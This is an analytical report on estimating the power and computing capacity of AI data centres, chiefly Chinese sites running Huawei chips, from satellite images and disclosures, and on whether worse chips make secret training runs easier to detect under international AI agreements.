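Floor area is a poor guide to computing power, as one large building shows. In August 2026 the Chinese green energy company Envision opened a data centre campus in Ulanqab, China, with one building of 120,000 square metres. Envision (2026) says that at full build-out the building will support up to a million accelerators and deliver 10²¹ operations a second. It gives no number format, but the total works out at 10¹⁵ operations a second for each of a million accelerators, which matches the round figure Huawei uses for the 950 at FP8.

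A million chips would only just fit. Huawei also plans a cluster of more than 524,000 Ascend 950DTs that would take up about 64,000 square metres, or about 8.2 chips a square metre, according to The Decoder's *Huawei doubles down on scale*. Envision's claim works out at 8.3. At Huawei's spacing, the racks would take up the entire floor area and leave no room for electrical equipment.

Power is a tighter limit. A million 950DTs in Huawei's cabinets would draw about 1.6 gigawatts, before cooling and the network between cabinets. Envision says the campus can grow to more than 2 gigawatts, which would be enough. But Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that SemiAnalysis, which visited in September, described a four-phase, 800-megawatt campus of which Envision had finished the first 120 megawatts. China Daily's *World's largest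 AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the building was already complete in August.

If all 120 MW went to servers and networking, it would run about 35,000 H100-equivalents of 950DTs or 150,000 of GB200s, measured at FP8. A million chips at Envision's stated speed would equal about 505,000 H100-equivalents. The same building could therefore hold anywhere from 35,000 to about half a million H100-equivalents, a range of about 14 to 1. Knowing the power narrows this to about 4 to 1, and the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing which chips are inside.

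A building's size is an equally poor guide to its computing capacity. Envision claims up to ten times as much computing per square metre as a conventional data centre. On the other Ulanqab campus, Epoch AI estimates that four operating buildings have a total of 221 MW of IT power, nearly twice what Envision had finished in its much larger building. One of the four has only 38 MW.

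## What satellite-based estimates of real sites show

The 221 MW figure for the second Ulanqab campus, which belongs to the Chinese data centre operator VNET, comes from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI has made similar estimates for 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Most are in the United States and use the newest accelerators, but a few in China appear to run on Huawei's chips or Nvidia's H20. Dividing each site's power by its compute gives kilowatts per H100-equivalent for real clusters, but this is a weak test of the ratios calculated from specifications, because at most sites the analysts calculated the compute from the power.

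### From cooling fans to megawatts

Analysts first locate a site using company announcements, news reports and social media, some of which give only a city or county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show equipment, but they are taken often enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. To see the equipment, analysts buy sharper commercial images or commission new ones.

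In the sharper images they identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter and each unit's floor space. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into megawatts of heat. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers each have two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a total of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, that flow can carry away 211.7 MW, less than 1% more than the model's estimate.

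The next step converts heat into IT power:

> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than servers and networking, such as lighting and losses in power supplies. It lies between 1 and the multiplier for total facility power, which Epoch AI sets at 1.2 for Google. Omaha's IT power is therefore between about 175 and 210 MW.

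Getting from power to compute requires knowing the chips. Where a company has disclosed them, the analysts multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip and by 1.14 for the rest of the IT equipment, and they trust the result more than a count of cooling units. Usually nobody has disclosed them. The analysts then look up which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened and assume that those are inside. For a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025, for example, they assume Nvidia's B200. The number of chips follows by division:

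> Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × 1.14)

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and uses Blackwell chips that draw 1,200 watts each. Including both overheads, each chip accounts for about 2.1 kW, so the site holds about 48,000 chips. Each is worth about 2.5 H100s at FP8, for a total of 121,000 H100-equivalents.

For chips from other makers, Epoch AI uses a combined overhead of 1.74, taken from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 rack. Applying this figure to a Huawei cluster assumes the same proportion of overhead as in Nvidia's rack, although the Huawei cluster's network is very different.

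### How wrong the estimates can be

The same cooling unit can remove up to twice or only half as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it, but errors in practice have been smaller. In the two cases where the analysts obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where they had another reference value, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, its predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that value. This second result makes the model look more accurate than it is, because the analysts had tuned it on the same reference data after finding larger errors at first. They say that, in general, an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 170 MW, that means a range of 121 to 238 MW.

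Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause larger errors. When the analysts applied their cooling tower model to a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for the building's size. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size.

Estimates are more reliable where several kinds of evidence exist. Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, based on cooling equipment, chips and direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

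All these figures describe capacity, the most power a site can draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the sites it covers typically average 60% to 80% of capacity. At that rate, a 170 MW cluster would draw 102 to 136 MW on average, so direct measurements of its electricity use or heat would suggest a smaller site than its cooling equipment does.

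### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei announced its data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, and satellite images show its construction from October 2023, when builders cleared the land. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 it had 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Builders cleared three zones at once. The West and South zones later got the dense cooling typical of AI buildings, but the North Zone did not.

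The table gives totals for the whole site as each building opens. The last column is the power each building adds divided by the compute it adds.

| Date | Building | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 | 2.2 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 87 | 41,000 | 2.0 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| December 2026 (expected) | 2 | 216 | 104,000 | 2.0 |
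| February 2028 (expected) | 6 | 351 | 141,000 | 3.6 |

A finished building may stand empty for months, so the analysts look for signs that its cooling is running. Satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, which leaves coloured fringes around anything that moves, including fan blades. Those fringes appeared at Building 1 in June 2025. In March 2026 water vapour hung over Building 1's cooling towers but not over Building 4's, where a crane was still standing. By May Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so the analysts counted it as open.

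The later dates are forecasts. A local government announced that Building 2 had passed a completion filing around 23 September 2026, and the analysts added three months for installing servers. For Building 6, they averaged the time earlier buildings took (roughly two years) and the time for a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus (an estimated 550 days). Work on Building 3 had not started by August, and a report that a second phase could bring the campus to 50 buildings remains unconfirmed.

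The analysts can't tell from turning fans how many racks hold chips, so they use a reported occupancy rate of about 76%. That rate covers the whole Horinger New Area, not Huawei's campus specifically. If Huawei fills its own buildings completely, the three open ones have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100-equivalents, a third more than the published estimate.

Ben Cottier gave more detail on the chips in a November 2026 report for the institute. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of his findings, the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Cottier inferred the mix from Huawei's chip sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. He estimated that the four finished buildings, three of which are operating, have 286 MW of cooling capacity. Multiplying that by the 76% occupancy gives 217 MW, almost exactly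 the 216 MW expected once Building 2 opens.

Cottier checked the power estimate against the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). Both have to supply the whole facility, including cooling and losses. Dividing by 1.4, the default multiplier for an operator like Huawei, leaves 217 MW of IT power from the substation and 164 MW from the generators. If both serve all four buildings, the substation figure is consistent with the estimate and the generator figure is a quarter lower, as is common at large AI sites. The substation's capacity also makes it less likely that the buildings are full, because running 286 MW of servers and networking would take about 400 MW at the same multiplier.

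These checks support the power estimate, but neither bears on how much computing the site does with that power.

### Four sites side by side

The obvious comparison for Horinger is Colossus 2, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 2 has more compute than any other site that Epoch AI tracks, and runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power, but Cottier's main finding, as summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that it has only 7% of the computing capacity.

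The table adds VNET's campus at Ulanqab and Alibaba's at Zhangbei, in Hebei province near Beijing.

| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent | Basis for the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 | Power estimate and Huawei's chip sales |
| VNET Ulanqab | Ascend 910C (assumed) | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 | Power estimate |
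| Alibaba Zhangbei | H20 (assumed) | 169 | 32,000 | 5.3 | Power estimate |
| Colossus 2 | Blackwell | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 | Company filing |

Horinger needs 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, and VNET's campus needs 2.1 times as much. Tom's Hardware reported a rated ratio of 2.3 between a 910C and a GB200, which falls between those two figures. Following the calculation through shows that this agreement between specifications and real clusters is weaker than it looks.

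### Why the agreement confirms so little

Where the analysts work out the compute from the power, the site's measurements drop out of the ratio. The estimated IT power appears once as the numerator and again inside the number of chips, so it cancels and leaves

> kW per H100-equivalent = (power per chip × overheads) ÷ (speed per chip ÷ speed of an H100)

Everything on the right comes from specifications and assumptions. If the analysts had miscounted half the cooling units, their estimates of the site's power and compute would both be wrong, but the ratio between them would be the same.

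Epoch AI estimates, for example, that VNET's campus had 38 MW of power and 21,000 H100-equivalents when its first building opened in July 2025, and 171 MW and 94,000 that November. It forecasts 700 MW and 388,000 for 2027. All three work out to about 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent, including the forecast for buildings that don't exist yet. That ratio is the assumed efficiency of a 910C, so it would be the same whatever chips VNET had installed.

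Even the assumption varies between sites. Horinger's 910Cs appear to need about 14% more power per H100-equivalent than VNET's, after subtracting a plausible allowance for Horinger's 8,000 older chips. No one has disclosed a chip count for either site, so the gap probably comes from the analysts' inputs rather than the machines.

For VNET, the type of chip is also a guess. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the site's user and the owner of its chips, but marks both as speculative. VNET has said only that the campus is oriented towards large language models and handles training-related requests. The satellite images would also fit a campus running on H20s, of which ByteDance was one of the three large buyers, or on smuggled Blackwells. With H20s, the campus's 221 MW would amount to about 42,000 H100-equivalents instead of 123,000, and with Blackwells to about 260,000.

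The evidence that the campus is running is also weaker than at Horinger. The analysts assume that a VNET building starts operating three months after its structure is complete, and they cite no turning fans or vapour at the four buildings they count as open.

The chip type at Horinger is much more certain, because Huawei owns the site and makes the chips. The mix of models, the number of full racks, and the power a 910C draws in service remain uncertain. Huawei's total chip production sets an independent upper limit on the number of chips at the site, but doesn't show how many are there. Its sales suggest that it had made enough to fill the site.

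### Colossus 2 as a real check

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) has better inputs, because SpaceX disclosed both chips and power in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public. The S-1 describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 MW. Together these come to about 440,000 chips and 830 MW. Epoch takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers alone, and multiplies by 1.14 to include the remaining IT equipment, which gives 946 MW.

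Satellite images provide an independent check on the 946 MW total. The cooling equipment would support about 850 MW of IT power and the site's power supply about 900 MW, both slightly below that total. If SpaceX meant all IT equipment and not just servers, the true total would be 830 MW, and the ratio would be 0.75 kW per H100-equivalent instead of 0.85. SemiAnalysis's estimate for the GB200 rack is between the two, at 0.80.

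So the Nvidia side of the comparison has some support outside the specifications, although SpaceX may have calculated its megawatt figure from Nvidia's ratings. The Huawei side has no such support, because no operator of a large Ascend site has published both its chip count and the power those chips use.

The ratio of power to compute also varies among American sites. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as the largest by power, at about 1,037 MW. Its compute is about 818,000 H100-equivalents, so it uses 1.27 kW per H100-equivalent, about 50% more than Colossus 2. Amazon can buy any chip it likes but often installs its own. A high ratio is therefore not a sign that a developer is restricted in which chips it can buy, even when an outsider knows both the power and the compute.

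### The H20 at Zhangbei

Alibaba's site has by far the worst ratio in the table. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) bases its estimate on satellite images, the cooling model and chip efficiency, with no company figures. It lists the cooling type as unknown, although it identifies chillers in the images. Half of the 169 MW also depends on the assumption that two of the later buildings would be finished by early January 2026. In December 2025, snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers on those buildings, where warm air would have melted it if the chillers had been running.

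An H20 counts as 15% of an H100, so 32,000 H100-equivalents is about 213,000 H20s. For that many chips, 169 MW works out to about 790 watts per chip. The H20 is rated at about 400 watts, so the estimate might be off by a factor of two.

The H20's multiplier of roughly 2.0 is plausible because the chip's 400 watts leaves out its share of the server and network. Including that equipment gives a multiplier of 1.74 for a GB200 rack, by Epoch AI's figures, and about 2.1 for an H100 server, where the other equipment is large compared with the chips. A weak chip in a server built for strong ones should have a high multiplier. Zhangbei's 5.3 kW per H100-equivalent also falls within the earlier estimate of 4.8 to 7.0 kW for the H20.

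This shows only that the assumption is reasonable. The 790 watts is another specification with overheads added, and the images would look the same if the buildings held other chips. At VNET's ratio, 169 MW of Ascend 910Cs would be about 94,000 H100-equivalents, three times the published figure. It is at least possible, given supply, that the site holds 213,000 H20s. ChinaTalk counted about 1.5 million H20s in China, so the site would have about a seventh of them, and Alibaba was among the largest buyers.

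### What else the published figures leave out

Epoch AI's H100-equivalents compare chips by their 8-bit speed. For Horinger, Epoch AI gives 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for each of the 113,000 chips. That is nearly twice the 910C's FP16 speed. Since the 910C has no FP8 mode, the per-chip figure is almost certainly its speed on 8-bit integers, which Epoch AI also accepts as an 8-bit speed. Integer arithmetic is useful for running finished models, but large training runs need floating-point numbers.

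Horinger's chips would therefore have to train in FP16, and the site would match only about 40,000 H100s training in FP8. Its power would be about 4.2 kW per H100-equivalent, roughly five times that of Colossus 2. That ratio is close to the 4.6 calculated from the specifications for a 910C against a GB200 using FP8, again because both start from the same ratings. The disadvantage in a real training run would be smaller, because Nvidia chips don't get the full benefit of FP8.

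The published costs aren't an independent check either, because Epoch AI calculates them by assuming $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, whatever the chips. This gives $6.4 billion for Horinger and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2. Horinger's estimated cost per H100-equivalent is about 2.5 times that of Colossus 2 only because its estimated IT power per H100-equivalent is about 2.5 times as high.

The Federation of American Scientists' work doesn't settle the matter either. It recommends satellite imagery as one of several layers of independent verification, but its study builds on the same data as Epoch AI's project and was written by someone who had worked on that project.

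Horinger's Building 6, which will use Huawei's Ascend 950 line and can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, could provide a better test. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT version and 76% occupancy, which gives 76,000 chips. The building adds 135 MW to the forecast, or 1.78 kW per chip. Huawei's cabinet uses 100 kW for 64 chips, or 1.56 kW per chip, and adding the usual 14% for other IT equipment gives the same 1.78 kW. The forecast power therefore appears to come directly from Huawei's specification.

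Once the building is finished, analysts can count its cooling units, estimate how much IT power they support, and compare that with a chip capacity from a separate source. If Huawei has specified its chips honestly and the building can hold what the reports claim, the cooling should support about 178 MW of IT power with every rack full. An estimate of 300 MW would be surprising, but 220 MW would be within the cooling model's normal error and therefore inconclusive.

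### DeepSeek's gigawatt

Announced power is a worse guide to compute than cooling equipment. DeepSeek's plan for its own data centre at Ulanqab is an example. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, citing Bloomberg, describes a site of roughly one gigawatt that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, but it has advertised for a senior data centre engineer to work in Ulanqab, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026).

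TechNode (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, with timing that depends on how many Huawei can produce. At 1.78 kW each, 160,000 chips would need about 285 MW of IT power, or 340 to 400 MW for the whole facility, which is well under half a gigawatt. TechNode also reports that the chips would use only part of the site's eventual capacity. Filling a full gigawatt of IT power would take about 560,000 of them.

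By Epoch AI's rating of the 950, the reported order is worth about 80,000 H100-equivalents, almost the same as Horinger has now. DeepSeek reportedly wants the chips for inference and currently has no plan to train on them, which fits its apparent practice of keeping Nvidia chips for its most important training runs. If so, the site adds nothing to the size of the company's training cluster, however much power it eventually draws. But the same chips can also train models, and DeepSeek could switch them to training without any change visible to satellites. The rated compute of 160,000 950DTs is about the same as that of the H100 cluster in the Grok-sized example, which took 90 days.

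Envision, like DeepSeek, has announced more capacity in the city than it has installed. According to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, which relays an Al Jazeera investigation based on satellite images, Envision handed over about 200 MW of its planned two-gigawatt campus in late October 2026 and expects a second phase to start work in the second quarter of 2027. The first phase replaced farmland and a small village in about 15 months, so the construction was quick and conspicuous, but it provides only about a tenth of the planned power.

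An observer who accepted DeepSeek's one-gigawatt figure and applied Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power would estimate that the company had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly fifteen times what the reported order would supply.

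## Whether a larger cluster is easier to find

The argument that export controls make secret training runs easier to catch has three premises: an evader must use worse chips than it would otherwise choose, a run on worse chips needs more power, and a site that uses more power is easier to find.

The evidence for the premise about chips is mixed. Smuggled chips and licensed H200s carry little or no power penalty, and Chinese companies have also rented good chips abroad. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models, and in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell chip. At 35% utilisation, that many B200s could complete about 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The rentals were legal, though the US rule released in November 2026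 blocks much of this route. Renting also suits a company that wants better chips more than one that wants secrecy, because the data centre's owner knows who its customer is and is subject to its own government.

The premise that these clusters use more power has better support. To complete the same training run in the same time, Huawei's 910C needs 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 by rated figures, and about four times as much at the utilisation developers have reported for mixture-of-experts models.

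The extra power that Huawei chips need makes a site easier to find only if the site would have been too small to stand out with Nvidia chips but is large enough to stand out with Huawei chips.

### Evidence for a line at 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection threshold at about 10 MW for a site that nobody has tried to hide. Their main evidence is *Data Center Classifier* (2025), Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. In his test, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

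This is weak evidence for a line at exactly 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 MW in Clymer's sample. If the program found ten sites out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If it found a hundred out of a hundred, the upper limit would be about 3%. The test also provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, because every site the program missed was smaller than 3.2 MW. The line could be well below 10 MW.

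Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure rests on this single study. They take the study as proof that detection is possible at 10 MW, and expect that smaller sites might be detectable with more effort or with intelligence agencies' unpublished methods.

They also give a physical reason for a threshold around this size. Large cooling towers and water-cooled chiller plants are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a smaller site tends to use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel. Their analysis compares sites of different sizes with ordinary American buildings.

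| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Same equipment on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a container | Similar units on 43% of buildings |

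A 10 MW site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are common on very large buildings but rare on ones that small, so an array of them looks out of place. Huawei's CloudMatrix weakens this clue slightly, because its less dense racks need a larger hall.

The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical of satellite searches. In a study of sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, it concludes that images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic for an analyst who doesn't know where to look. One of its examples is a planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024, five months before the developer announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. An analyst could have seen that someone was building there, but not that it would be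 a data centre.

The study also describes automated detection of data centres as still mostly conceptual, although Clymer had already published his program. Both can be true, because a program that recognises known data centres in images may still wrongly flag many other large buildings when it searches a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report the rate of false alarms. If an analyst ran the program on 100,000 large buildings and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, the analyst would have about 1,000 false alarms to check by other means.

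All of this assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. If the owner is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end to be difficult to conceal. Drawing 2.3 times as much power moves a site only about a third of the way across this tenfold range on a logarithmic scale. A hidden cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents would draw 16 MW with GB200s and 37 MW with 910Cs. The 910C cluster is probably easier to find, but either might be successfully hidden.

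### Which runs worse chips would expose

If the line is at 10 MW, the largest run that stays below it follows from rearranging the power formula:

> Largest run = 10 MW ÷ (power per unit of rated compute) × utilisation × seconds

A GB200 rack draws 145 kW, so 10 MW supplies about 69 racks with a combined rated compute of 1.24 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at FP16. Over 100 days at 35% utilisation they complete

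> 1.24 × 10¹⁹ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The same 10 MW powers about 18 CloudMatrix pods, which complete 1.6 × 10²⁵. The next table gives both figures, with the H100 and H20 for comparison. Instead of 35% utilisation, the last column uses the earlier central case for MoE models, which is 28% on Nvidia chips and 16% on the 910C.

| Chip | H100-equivalents in 10 MW | Largest 100-day run, 35% utilisation (10²⁵ FLOP) | Largest 100-day run, central case (10²⁵ FLOP) |
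|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 12,500 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| H100 | 6,900 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Ascend 910C | 5,400 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| H20 (est.) | 1,400–2,100 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.3–0.5 |

At equal utilisation, a run of between 1.6 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take a site over 10 MW on 910Cs but not on GB200s. Outside that range, the choice between the two chips doesn't change whether the site exceeds 10 MW. In the central case, the range widens to between 0.7 and 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An evader limited to H20s would exceed 10 MW with a run of about 0.4 to 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so using H20s would help observers much more than using 910Cs.

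The range is narrow compared with the spread of compute across familiar models. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so at 35% utilisation a developer could have trained it in 100 days under 10 MW on any chip in the table. Huawei's Pangu Ultra took about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and training it in 100 days on 910Cs would need less than 10 MW at 35% utilisation but more at 16%. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is at the very top of the range. Grok 4 took about 13 times as much compute as a 10 MW site of GB200s could deliver in 100 days. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate the largest runs pass through a range 2.3 times wide in about six months.

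The limits in proposed international agreements mostly fall outside the range too. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would cap the compute of a training run, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

| Run at the ceiling | GB200 | Ascend 910C | H20 (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.3 MW | 0.6 MW | 1.6–2.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.7 MW | 6.2 MW | 16–24 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 270 MW | 620 MW | 1,600–2,300 MW |

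A cluster that just exceeds the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling stays below the 10 MW line on every chip, and one that just exceeds the 10²⁷ ceiling is far above it on every chip. The choice of chip changes the outcome only at the 10²⁵ ceiling, and even there the 910C crosses the line only at the lower utilisation of the central case, where it needs about 13.5 MW. (The earlier figure of 11 MW assumed that the GB200 cluster it was scaled from ran at 35% utilisation, not 28%.) The outcome also depends on how far the violator exceeds the ceiling. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would break the 10²⁵ ceiling but stay under 10 MW on GB200s, while the same run would need 18 MW on 910Cs.

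These results depend on where the line is. If it is at 3.2 MW, the size of the largest site that Clymer's program missed, the range at equal utilisation is 0.5 to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP crosses the line on 910Cs but not on GB200s. If the line is at 100 MW, below which Epoch AI may miss many sites, the range is 1.6 to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figures also count only IT power. If the 10 MW includes cooling and conversion losses, every run size in the first table falls by 17% to 29%, but the ratios between chips stay the same.

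Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW and 10,000 H100-equivalents as the same size, a common shorthand that is roughly right for H100s (their servers alone would draw about 13 MW) but not for other chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 8 MW with GB200s, 18 MW with 910Cs and 48 to 70 MW with H20s. The amount of cooling equipment a cluster needs depends on its power draw, so a rule written in H100-equivalents would overstate how well observers can find clusters of the newest chips and understate how well they can find clusters of restricted ones.

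### From a building to a training run

An observer who finds a building with heavy cooling still has to establish whether it holds AI chips, and then what those chips are doing. The cluster's extra power use helps much less with these two steps than with finding the building.

A site of 10 MW is not unusual. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data centre industry, estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. They put the typical new data centre at about 20 MW. Only a small fraction of the large ones held a supercomputer. The estimate is now more than three years old, and Koopmanschap and Barten think it was probably too low even for 2023, because it leaves out many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves.

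Still, far fewer data centres are above 10 MW than below it. Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, more than twenty times the number above 10 MW. An intelligence agency could examine a thousand large sites one by one. It would struggle to do the same for tens of thousands of small ones, and even more for the millions of ordinary buildings that use as much power as the smallest data centres.

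AI clusters are hard to distinguish from general-purpose ones from the outside. Pilz and Heim note that both use similar buildings and servers, so an observer may need to know the hardware to tell them apart. Dense cooling has since made some AI sites easier to recognise, but this helps less with Huawei's cooler CloudMatrix racks.

Even careful searches for AI sites have found only a minority of the chips. In November 2025, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted Epoch AI as saying that many data centres under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch AI had catalogued held about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. Epoch AI looked only for large, well-documented sites, so most of the other 85% is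 not hidden, and a site's absence from the catalogue is no reason for suspicion.

**Electricity records** could in principle reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A cluster that needs 10 MW instead of 4 because its chips are worse is more noticeable to its electricity supplier but is still one of many steady loads. Getting the records also requires the supplier's cooperation, which a state breaking an agreement is unlikely to arrange, and they miss sites that generate their own power.

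Heat is a more direct measure of activity. Thermal satellites record infrared radiation instead of visible light, and the Federation of American Scientists expects them to show heat from roofs, chillers and substations. SatVu, a commercial operator, launched its HotSat-2 satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The company claims in Payload, a space industry publication, that its images can show when a data centre starts operating, possibly before the owner announces it. SatVu is selling these images to investors. However, detecting that a known site has switched on is easier than finding an unknown one.

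A thermal image would show about 2.3 times as much heat from a 910C cluster as from a GB200 cluster with the same rated compute. But it can't show which chips produce the heat, so an observer who assumes Nvidia chips would overestimate the compute at a Huawei site. For enforcement, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate, because it would lead to an unnecessary inspection rather than a missed violation.

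Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail than a satellite can, but only from the outside, and a state can refuse them entry to its airspace. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect vibration from compressors and fans, including underground, but they have to be close to the building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

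A site's use is the hardest thing to learn about it. Epoch AI acknowledges, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. Epoch AI also counts groups of buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one AI data centre, though it says they may or may not share a network, so the size of a campus doesn't show whether the whole campus can work on one training run. The Federation of American Scientists finds images useful for checking construction and visible equipment, but not for measuring computing activity inside.

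For this reason Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. They propose six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features built into chips, devices that monitor the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power inside a data centre, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three depend on people. A cluster of 910Cs has 3.2 times as many chips as a GB200 cluster with the same rated compute and almost ten times as many racks, so it probably needs more people to deliver, install and repair the equipment. That might make it easier to expose than its power use alone suggests, although nobody has measured the effect.

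Baker and colleagues also distinguish finding undeclared sites from accounting for everything that happens at known ones, and worse chips don't make the second task easier. Huawei has no reason to hide its campus at Horinger, which has an estimated 170 MW of IT power. Chips using a tenth of that power could complete a training run of about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation, which is more than a hidden 10 MW site with the same chips could do.

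### Slower runs

An evader that can train for longer doesn't need the extra power. A 10 MW site of 910Cs needs 230 days to do the training that a 10 MW site of GB200s does in 100 days. In the central case, the 910C site needs about 400 days, which is longer than the one year that Erben and colleagues report as the likely limit for any run.

Training for longer doesn't remove the disadvantage of worse chips, although the objection is right that a power limit alone doesn't cap the size of the run. An evader with GB200s could also run for 230 days and complete 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP without exceeding 10 MW. Some runs would exceed 10 MW on worse chips but not on GB200s. With more training time, the smallest and largest of these runs both grow, but the ratio between them stays the same.

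A longer training run also leaves more time for a secret project to be discovered. If the chance of discovery were 5% each month, to pick a number for illustration, it would be about 16% over 100 days and 32% over 230. This risk comes mostly from staff, suppliers and intelligence work. Satellite images add little, because a finished building changes very little from month to month.

### Training across several sites

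Splitting a training run across several sites reduces the power each one draws. In the earlier example from Scher and Thiergart, each of the twenty sites draws about 6 MW, which is below the 10 MW threshold. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

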